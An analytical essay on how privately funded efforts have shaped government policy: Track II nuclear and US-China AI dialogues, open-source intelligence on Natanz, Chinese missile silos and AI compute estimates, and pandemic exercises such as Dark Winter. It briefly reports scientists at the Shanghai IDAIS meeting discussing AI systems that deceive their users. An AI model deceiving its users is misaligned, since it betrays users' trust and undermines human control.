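In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban, partly because it thought the Soviets could cheat. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental charity, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations near both countries' main test sites. Private donors, including Ploughshares, paid for the American side of the work. By July American seismologists were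 recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

The high-frequency waves from an underground explosion fade as they travel through rock, so a station thousands of kilometres away can miss a small test or mistake it for an earthquake. The new stations showed that the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan carries these waves unusually well, which meant monitors inside the country could detect quite small explosions. This finding is based on recordings rather than participants' memories.

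The participants also claim that the project ended the Soviet practice of refusing foreign inspectors and led to an official experiment in 1988, when each government measured one of the other's nuclear tests. Evangelista largely supports them. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet side, also advised Gorbachev and could take the idea straight to him. But Gorbachev had already offered on-site inspection in January 1986, so he may have been using the scientists to demonstrate an existing policy. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. The United States went on testing until 1992, and the complete test ban signed in 1996 has never entered into force.

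Still, private money mattered much more clearly here than in either set of conferences. The US government had the money and the seismologists, but it did not want a complete test ban and had no reason to help prove that one could be verified. The government very probably would not have made the same agreement that year.

### Scientists and former officials talk about AI

*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, convenes the one best known among scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, signed IDAIS's first three statements,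 and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice.

The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for IDAIS of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2025 grant equals about 0.05% of that year's AI safety giving, which adds up to $566 million in Manifund's figures. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation supports international cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China.

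The Venice statement called for countries to prepare for AI emergencies. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* reports that in Shanghai the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive their users, and urged governments to cooperate on keeping advanced systems under human control. These statements are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists take extreme risks seriously and will say so publicly, but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's position, because it did not sign them.

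OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings with the knowledge of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. People involved claimed that proposals from the talks fed into discussions around that year's UN Security Council meeting on AI and the British AI summit, but the evidence for this is their own testimony, some of it anonymous.

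A government would probably have paid for some of these talks. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes a 2025 conference hosted by Singapore, at which more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research. A neutral state can therefore bring scientists together on fairly uncontroversial questions. A third government would find it harder to host talks about how the American and Chinese militaries use AI without becoming a party to them.

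### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

| Date | Unofficial | Official |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua talks begin | – |
| October 2022 | – | The United States commits itself to keeping humans involved in nuclear launch decisions |
| November 2023 | – | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | – | The two governments hold their first AI talks, in Geneva |
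| August 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua publish their glossary | – |
| November 2024 | – | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control nuclear weapons decisions |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi agree to start a new AI dialogue |
| 3 September 2026 | A Tsinghua expert proposes emergency contact points | – |
| 25 September 2026 | – | The United States announces the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |

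The 2024 nuclear agreement is the main success participants claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined such talks, told KPBS it was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation in the Brookings talks, says participants there had already identified the agreement's principle as common ground. However, *China-US launch AI dialogue*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the official talks of May 2024.

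The Pentagon had already published the principle in 2022, when Kahl was its head of policy, so a Track II dialogue wasn't needed to come up with it. It is less clear why China accepted it. The Brookings talks may well have helped by giving Chinese experts several years to get used to the idea, but Chinese officials, the only people who could confirm this, have not done so.

The effect of the 2026 dialogue is even harder to trace. One apparent link is Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks. Xiao (2026) suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that agencies in both countries name contact points for AI emergencies. Three weeks later the governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

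But the idea was much older than her article. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency AI channel as early as the 2023 summit. It also reports that American officials explored reviving the idea in May 2026 because Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, had alarmed both governments. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The unofficial talks continued throughout this period, so they cannot explain why Washington changed its mind in 2026.

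Privately funded dialogues might have influenced the agenda for official US-China talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Track II participants had discussed all of these ideas, but so had AI companies, the state institutes and many Washington think tanks.

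### Who is in the room, and can they speak freely?

China-US Focus criticizes recent AI dialogues for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy or the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. IDAIS partly addresses this by including scientists, but it attracts those who already worry about extreme risks. The 2023 Geneva meetings included American AI companies but not ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. When Kimmel asked experts to rate 12 possible topics for official talks, Track II participants thought progress was more feasible than former negotiators did on nearly all of them. The former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software.

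Talks need more than technical expertise to work. Scott Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that in 2024 the American government sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls. Unofficial talks could help prevent such mismatches if participants tell their governments beforehand what the other side wants to discuss.

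Chinese participants usually work for state institutions and cannot openly contradict their government. Soviet scientists were in the same position, and in the early 1960s staff of a US Senate subcommittee treated Pugwash as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. But a participant close to power may be a better messenger than an independent one. Velikhov was useful to the NRDC because Gorbachev listened to him. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, also says people speak more candidly in private, when they don't need to reach a public consensus. These are good reasons to hold dialogues if the aim is to learn what Beijing thinks or to pass it an idea, but not if the aim is to get an independent Chinese judgement of the risks.

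Attending can also be risky. Xiao worries that researchers may find it harder to travel or take part in academic exchanges afterwards, and recommends meeting online or in third countries. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans from negotiating without authorisation with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under it, and a conviction is unlikely for experts who exchange views without claiming to represent their government. Export controls are a more practical concern, because an engineer who explains controlled technology at a meeting may be breaking the law. Organisers can reduce these risks by telling both governments about the meeting and agreeing on what participants will not discuss.

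### What if nothing comes of the talks?

Some American critics think China gains from talks that go on without result, because the talks delay decisions it dislikes. Kimmel accepts that both governments may sometimes want to talk but do nothing. The objection about delay is more serious for official talks, since a government can postpone a policy for the sake of a negotiation but has little reason to do so for a private seminar. A fruitless Track II dialogue is more likely to waste the donor's money and the participants' time.

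Ryan Hass, who helps run the Brookings talks, says progress is "jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. That fits the nuclear record, but a donor could use it to excuse any number of meetings that achieve nothing. Twelve dialogues on AI already exist, and several probably draw on the same experts. With logarithmic returns, a thirteenth of the same kind would add little, because it would enlarge the field by only 8%. One that brought in engineers from the Chinese companies missing from the current dialogues might be worth much more.

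Donors could also ask for better evidence of influence. An unusual idea or phrase that appears first in a dialogue and later in a government document is more convincing than a general theme like "human control". The definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, for example, are specific enough to recognise if the official talks adopt them. On the incident channel, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the governments must still agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. If a dialogue proposed a particular threshold now and the governments later chose it, that would be stronger evidence than another participant's recollection, especially if an official who had not attended confirmed where the threshold came from.

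Evidence of what these talks achieve is hard to collect because the talks are confidential, and governments value them partly because they can deny any connection with them. Participants could preserve evidence by depositing dated notes in an archive, sealed for 20 years. The notes would be released too late to inform donors' current grants, but they would give historians better evidence than memoirs.

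## What does privately funded open-source intelligence add to what governments know?

Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and other American intelligence agencies, $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026. At that rate, the programme spends in under four minutes what the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington nonprofit that studies secret nuclear sites, receives in a year. Such private groups rarely discover a nuclear site before American intelligence does, but they can publish what they find. In AI, where companies hold most of the secrets, private researchers may also be giving governments new information.

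The intelligence figure comes from ExecutiveGov, which lists another $31 billion for military intelligence. The institute had four employees and revenue of $538,050 in 2022, according to Akarinohon's *Institute for Science and International Security*. Comparing the totals exaggerates the gap, because the intelligence budget also pays for agents, intercepted messages and work on every other threat. The share spent on watching nuclear sites is secret.

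Private analysts who work from commercial images have no secret source to protect, so outsiders can check and use what they publish. Another government can buy the same images and test the analysis, a newspaper can publish the analysis, and a member of parliament can ask a minister about it.

### The enrichment plant at Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak. The group described the Natanz site as a plant for making reactor fuel. The institute used the group's rough location to search the archive of the image seller DigitalGlobe and found a picture of Natanz from 16 September.

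On 12 December the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published its analysis. The institute thought Natanz was most likely a gas centrifuge plant for enriching uranium and unlikely to be a fuel factory. Arak was easier to identify. In CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002), the institute's Corey Hinderstein pointed to a Z-shaped structure and compared the site to heavy water plants in Pakistan.

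The images showed large buildings being built underground at Natanz, but they weren't enough to identify the site, so the institute also relied on confidential sources. US officials then confirmed the finding to CNN. The work on Arak can therefore fairly be called open-source, but the work on Natanz was only partly so.

Three months later Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared the picture with a newer one and estimated the plant's capacity. They measured two underground halls of about 190 by 170 metres each, or roughly 60,000 square metres together. Allowing about one square metre per centrifuge, they estimated that the halls could hold 50,000 centrifuges. If each did up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the plant could do up to 250,000 units a year. About 10,000 units a year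 would produce enough highly enriched uranium for three bombs.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) later reported that Iran planned to install over 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The match with the institute's estimate is less impressive than it looks, because the agency's head had visited Natanz three weeks before the estimate appeared, and the institute used other sources besides the images. The institute also overestimated the output per machine, since Iran's first centrifuges managed about one separative work unit a year at best. Floor space indicates only how many machines could fit, and Natanz had about 15,000 in 2025.

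### What did publication change in Iran?

Governments and the IAEA learned about Natanz before the NCRI, an opposition group, made it public. Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert on nuclear weapons, cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year and gave the IAEA its coordinates in mid-2002. The agency then studied commercial images itself. Lewis thinks someone leaked the information to the NCRI, which would explain why the group knew the location but got the purpose wrong.

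The IAEA was already arranging to inspect the sites when the institute published. It had asked Iran about both of them in September 2002, and Iran had agreed to a visit. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, Iran had postponed the visit to February before the institute published. The visit took place that February. David Albright, the institute's founder, argues in FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that the publicity forced Iran to admit to the programme after months of stalling. He says the IAEA director's office was nervous at first and later thanked him. Iran might well have postponed again without the publicity, but Albright is not a neutral witness.

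Publishing the images changed what American officials could say. In August a State Department spokesman had refused to discuss the opposition group's claims because they involved intelligence. The day after the images came out, another spokesman used them to argue that Iran was burying the plant to protect it, as VOA's *State Department* (2002) reports. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Unclassified Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Technology* also cited press reports and commercial images.

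This convenience carries the risk that officials could leak a claim to a friendly research group and then cite the group as independent confirmation. The institute was less open to that suspicion because in the same period it disputed the Bush administration's claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges. But readers could check only its reading of the images, not its confidential sources on Natanz.

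The inspectors also learned things that satellite images could not show. They found about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a pilot plant, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the plant's progress surprised them. Iran had not yet been obliged to declare Natanz, because its agreement required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The breaches the IAEA reported in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had secretly imported in 1991. The agency established that import by repeatedly questioning the supplier country.

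The Institute for Science and International Security bought the images as part of a longer project on Iran, for which it named no donor. Its *Institute Funders* lists the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur, but also the US Department of Energy and the IAEA. The Natanz work is therefore a good example of independent research, but philanthropy may not have been its only funder.

### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

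The Natanz analysts started with a name and a rough location, whereas Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis found the first of China's new missile silo fields by studying commercial satellite images of the desert for weeks. Lewis works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California funded by foundation grants and government contracts.

The two men compared four months of images from the company Planet Labs with pictures from the previous week. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *U.S.: China is building nuclear missile silos in desert*, they saw circular excavations, long trenches for communications cables, and buildings like the control centres at other Chinese launch sites. They counted 119 silos near the city of Yumen. The Washington Post reported the find on 30 June 2021.

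On 26 July, the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* described a site near Hami, 380 kilometres from the first, where construction had begun in March. The federation estimated that it would hold about 110 silos. Only 14 had protective domes, and builders had cleared the soil for another 19. The rest were places in a grid where silos seemed likely to go. The federation's nuclear researchers depended largely on foundations, including MacArthur, which had already announced that it would stop funding nuclear security work.

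On 12 August the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, reported a third missile silo field, in Inner Mongolia (Arms Control Association, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). A government body can evidently do this work in public when it is allowed to use commercial images. If Eveleth had missed the Yumen field, someone else would probably have found it soon.

CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) says that commercial satellites have ended governments' near-monopoly on this kind of information. The title is right about who told the public, but American intelligence very probably knew already, since a building site covering hundreds of square kilometres is hard to miss. Lewis and Eveleth themselves point out in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that three Pentagon reports, from 2018 to 2020, had said China was considering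 silos for its newest long-range missile. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, responded to the Hami report by saying that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

Strategic Command had warned of rapid growth in China's arsenal without showing the public where the silos were. The Pentagon described the three silo fields in its annual report that November. The private researchers therefore published the news about four months earlier and, more importantly, let people outside the American government verify it. Their work also helped a cause that many of their donors oppose, because members of Congress who wanted new American missiles cited the silos as a reason to build them.

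### What the pictures leave out

Counting silos does not show how many missiles they hold. China might have planned to move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target all of them. Lewis leaned strongly towards this explanation in 2021, while Eveleth was neutral. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles across the three fields, which have about 320 silos. Outsiders still cannot tell from commercial images whether the rest will stay empty.

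Open-source researchers have made much larger errors. In 2011 a team of Georgetown University students, led by the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, studied China's military tunnels and suggested that they might hide as many as 3,000 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. The length of the tunnels was poor evidence of what was in them. Karber's team had made its evidence public, so other researchers could challenge the study more easily than they could a mistaken intelligence assessment.

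Underground sites are still hard to evaluate, even for experienced analysts. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* listed severe damage but acknowledged that some sites, especially underground ones, needed further assessment. Albright said he did not know what trucks had removed before the bombing.

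Researchers also depend on commercial satellite images, which governments can restrict. American operators need a federal licence, and the US government can limit what they collect or sell on national security grounds. It can also buy exclusive rights to images, as it did in 2001 with one commercial satellite's pictures of Afghanistan, and a research group with half a million dollars a year cannot outbid it. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. Foreign satellites make a complete blackout harder to impose.

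Publishing a site may also alert a government to what it should hide. After the Iranian opposition group named a site at Lavizan-Shian in Tehran in 2003, Iran razed the buildings and removed soil. Satellite images exposed the demolition, but inspectors had lost much of the evidence. China had already put domes over its silos before anyone published the locations of the silo fields. A radar image in July 2021 showed only outlines beneath one dome, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*. It seems sensible to give inspectors a chance to visit a small site before publishing it, but a silo field is so big that delaying publication would do little to protect the evidence.

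### Estimating an AI company's computing power

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, uses similar methods to measure AI progress. One of its main measures is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The estimate is fairly easy when a company publishes the number of adjustable values in the model and the number of pieces of text it trained on. Researchers multiply these two numbers together, then multiply the result by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Meta published.

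Many companies keep these numbers secret. Epoch then works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

OpenAI never published the compute for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Unofficial reports said that it used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed. Each chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. Taking 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34% of peak speed gives:

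25,000 × 312 trillion × 8.2 million × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Taking the reported inputs at face value would narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the reports are accurate. The uncertainty matters legally because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was probably above that threshold, but Epoch's range extends below it.

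Epoch studies data centres by combining satellite images with building and pollution permits, company filings and public statements. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment sits on roofs or beside the buildings, where analysts can count the units and measure their fans. If they counted 200 units and estimated that each could remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the site could cool about 300 megawatts of equipment. Epoch warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two either way, so the real capacity in this example might be anywhere from 150 to 600 megawatts. A permit for the site's power supply could narrow the range a lot.

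As with the silos, a building's capacity does not show how it is used. A company might leave part of a new building empty or use its electricity to serve customers instead of training models. Even a perfect power estimate would not show which model the company was training there or how capable that model was.

### Who relies on Epoch, and who pays it?

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, and Stanford University's AI Index both use Epoch's data. Epoch probably adds more to what governments know than the nuclear researchers do, at least in countries that don't require companies to report their training runs. The Biden administration issued an order in 2023 that required this for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government can demand better figures than Epoch's from companies on its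 own territory, but it has much less power over companies abroad. Public estimates also let smaller countries follow an industry they can't inspect.

Coefficient Giving has been Epoch's main donor. It funds AI safety because it thinks advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so it has an interest in evidence of rapid progress. Epoch publishes its calculations, so others can challenge a biased estimate fairly easily. Epoch had a more awkward conflict of interest with OpenAI, which paid it to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, after it had announced the test, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. The compute estimates don't depend on that test, but OpenAI is one of the companies they cover.

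### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The nuclear groups have weaker finances than Epoch. The MacArthur Foundation's *Institute for Science and International Security* lists six grants to Albright's institute between 2006 and 2016, totalling about $1.5 million, and none since. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Science and International Security* describes a June 2016 award for work on Iran as a "final grant".

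A different donor has largely replaced them. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Institute For Science and International Security* show $892,000 in grants from 2020 to 2024, including $700,000 from the Marcus Foundation. Its founder, the late Home Depot co-founder Bernard Marcus, also supported the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The funding doesn't make the institute's measurements wrong, and Albright was worried about Iran long before 2020. But a group that gets nearly four-fifths of its recorded grants from one donor might hesitate to publish something that donor would dislike. Having several donors who disagreed about Iran would reduce that risk.

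The centre where Lewis works has long trained and employed graduate students from the Monterey institute that houses it. Middlebury College, which runs the institute, announced in August 2025 that it would end the institute's residential graduate programmes by June 2027. The centre is not one of those programmes, but their closure is a problem for it. The Federation of American Scientists looks more secure since Carnegie raised its support in 2024.

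Epoch can apply for funding from AI safety donors, who gave more than ten times as much in 2025 as foundations used to give to all nuclear issues in a normal year. It needs some of that money to keep updating its estimates, since a data centre can grow by hundreds of megawatts in a year. The nuclear analysts also need steady funding, because they can recognise a new silo field only if they know what the same stretch of desert looked like before.

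## Do privately funded pandemic exercises change government preparedness?

Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, is the pandemic exercise with the strongest claim to have changed government policy. But it was publicly funded, and the White House acted on it only after the 11 September attacks. Donors have since funded Clade X, Event 201 and other exercises, but there is little sign that governments prepared differently because of them.

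In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision makers in an invented crisis. The organisers describe how an outbreak begins, show mock news reports and ask for decisions, such as who should get scarce vaccine. They then describe how the outbreak has worsened and ask for further decisions. The players are often former officials, who know how government works and whose opinions current officials take seriously. Afterwards the organisers publish lessons from the exercise.

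| Exercise | Invented outbreak | Players | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Smallpox attack on three US cities | Mostly former US officials | An institute that Congress funded |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Release of an engineered virus | Former US officials and a member of Congress | Open Philanthropy |
| Crimson Contagion, January–August 2019 | Influenza from China | Federal, state and local officials | US government |
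| Event 201, October 2019 | Coronavirus from Brazilian pig farms | Business leaders and health officials | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI's Munich exercise, March 2021 | Engineered monkeypox | Health and security experts from several countries | Open Philanthropy |

### Dark Winter

John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had the idea for Dark Winter. Its main designers were Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and two colleagues from the research institute ANSER. Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself.

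In the scenario, terrorists infected 3,000 people with smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that six days after the players learned of the outbreak, 15 states had cases and only 1.25 million doses were left. After 13 days there were 16,000 cases, 1,000 people had died and the vaccine had run out. Advisers told the players that in the worst case 3 million people would catch smallpox and 1 million would die.

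Any success of the Dark Winter exercise should be credited mostly to federal funding, not private donors. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City funded the exercise (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Dark Winter*). The institute was a nonprofit, but a special appropriation from Congress paid for its work (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism*, 2010), and it closed after losing its federal money (KGOU, *Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism to Close*, 2014). Philanthropy may have helped indirectly, because the Sloan Foundation supported the Johns Hopkins centre in its early years.

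### Did it lead to the vaccine purchase?

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The CDC orders 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine |
| 22–23 June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place |
| 23 July 2001 | Nunn testifies about it to Congress |
| 11 September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| Later in September | O'Toole and others brief Vice President Dick Cheney |
| 4 October 2001 | Doctors diagnose the first anthrax case, and President Bush agrees to buy vaccine for everyone |
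| 28 November 2001 | The government orders another 155 million doses |

The first order of smallpox vaccine, which Democracy Now!'s *Bio-Terrorism–a Phantom Menace?* (2000) reported at the time, came nine months before Dark Winter. The exercise could therefore explain why the government decided to buy so much more vaccine, but not why it was already buying some.

Usborne (2001), in *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines*, reported that Cheney accepted the need for a dose for every American after watching a video of Dark Winter. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that O'Toole later joined, claims that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of her briefing, but the large contract came about two months later. The claim may refer to Bush's decision, or to an extension of the first order, which had grown to 54 million doses by November.

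The new smallpox vaccine contract cost $428 million, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Administration Orders Smallpox Vaccine* (2001). With the earlier order and diluted doses of old vaccine, it would give the country enough for 286 million people.

The attacks probably mattered much more than the exercise. The government kept to its existing plan for 80 days after Dark Winter, and Nunn's testimony in July did not lead to a large new order. Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, calls the anthrax letters a catalyst for immediate action. The health department's spending on civilian biodefense rose from $271 million to nearly $3 billion in one year, though smallpox vaccine was only part of that. The officials Rose interviewed also linked the administration's worry about smallpox to its suspicions about Iraq.

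Health Secretary Tommy Thompson's stated reason for buying 300 million doses had little to do with any scenario. He thought Americans would feel more comfortable knowing that the stockpile held a dose for each of them.

Still, Dark Winter probably affected what frightened officials bought. After 11 September they wanted to do something about terrorism, and the exercise's organisers had a film, a team ready to give briefings and a shortage to point to that one contract would fix. Donald Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, helped bring the exercise to the White House's attention. But he was also advising Thompson, so he could have argued for the vaccine without the exercise. If Dark Winter raised the chance of the $428 million order by only 5 percentage points (an invented figure), it increased expected spending on the vaccine by about $21 million, almost certainly far more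 than the exercise cost. Whether that was a good result depends on whether the country needed the vaccine.

### Ten new cases or three?

The designers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. Starting from 3,000 cases, a lower rate makes an enormous difference:

| Generation of cases | Ten infections per case | Three infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 |
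| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

J. Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that smallpox patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only once they had symptoms, and by then most were too ill to leave their beds. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate them "totally unrealistic".

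Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, writes that the designers studied 34 European outbreaks and took their transmission rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate to produce an escalating crisis, not because it was the most likely. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* adds that the Yugoslav outbreak mainly affected marginalised Kosovo Albanians, who had little access to public health services. The high rate may therefore have reflected poor local services as much as the virus. Yugoslavia stopped the outbreak through quarantine and mass vaccination.

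O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, answered that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". This is a good defence of the exercise as training, since leaders learn little from an outbreak that dies out quickly, but a poor one of using the results to set policy, as happened when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the scenario several times. The designers' own centre used more cautious assumptions in Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise about another smallpox attack. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, each of the first patients infected three people, and each of those infected 0.25 people on average once vaccination and other measures had begun.

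The government's own estimate was more modest. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, CDC researchers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) also assumed three infections per case, which they considered higher than most historical averages. They concluded that 40 million doses should be adequate, the number the CDC had ordered before Dark Winter.

However, their model began with 100 infected people, and Dark Winter began with 3,000. With 100, quarantine and vaccination together ended the outbreak after about 4,200 cases. Past outbreaks had taken a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop. Thirty times as many initial infections would mean about 126,000 cases and, at the same number of doses per case, about 270 million doses. Health workers would probably need fewer doses per case in such a large epidemic. Even so, a person who accepted Lane's rate of spread and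 feared a large attack could still have wanted vaccine for nearly everyone, so the critics had not shown that the purchase was a mistake, although they were right about the spread.

Their case against vaccinating people in advance was stronger. In December 2002 Bush announced a programme to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, and then up to 10 million people in health care and the emergency services. Some recipients developed inflammation of the heart, many health workers refused the vaccine, and the programme stalled after roughly 39,000 vaccinations. Dark Winter was at most one of several causes of the programme, but the episode shows that frightening officials can also lead to bad policy.

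### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins centre ran the Clade X exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. In the scenario, a group that wanted to reduce the world's population released an engineered virus. The virus had killed about 150 million people by the end, and the organisers projected up to 900 million deaths without a vaccine. According to the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018), eight former senior officials and a current member of Congress played in front of 150 guests. The centre also streamed the event live. Open Philanthropy, which had given the centre $16 million the year before, funded the exercise. A one-day event is very unlikely to have cost more than a small part of that sum.

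NTI and its partners repeated Clade X for congressional staff that July, again with Open Philanthropy's support. Three members of Congress and two senior administration officials played in another version in January 2019, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019).

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drew six goals from Clade X, including a stronger public health system and the ability to make vaccines against new pathogens within months. It is hard to find a government decision that followed from them. Days before the exercise, the White House had broken up its National Security Council team for global health security, and did not restore it until 2021. A national biodefense strategy appeared in September 2018, but Congress had ordered it in 2016. Susan Brooks, the member of Congress who played in the exercise, sponsored a preparedness law that passed in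 2019, but it was mainly a scheduled renewal of existing programmes. The United States did get a COVID-19 vaccine within a year, largely because of research that NIH had funded before the exercise.

Event 201, a pandemic exercise, took place in New York on 18 October 2019. In its scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation co-hosted the exercise, which Open Philanthropy funded. The hosts published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. The first was that governments and businesses should plan how they would use companies' essential capabilities in a pandemic.

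Scientists had identified the real coronavirus ten days earlier. No government had time to act on this advice, so it is unfair to say that governments ignored Event 201. The exercise's participants included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, and a senior official from the American CDC. The exercise could still have helped them react faster, but neither country's response in January 2020 suggests that it did.

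### NTI's exercises in Munich

Since 2019, NTI has run exercises with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. In the 2021 scenario, terrorists released an engineered strain of monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia, and the virus killed 270 million people. NTI recommended that governments act on early warnings without waiting for certainty, and it called for a new international fund for pandemic preparedness.

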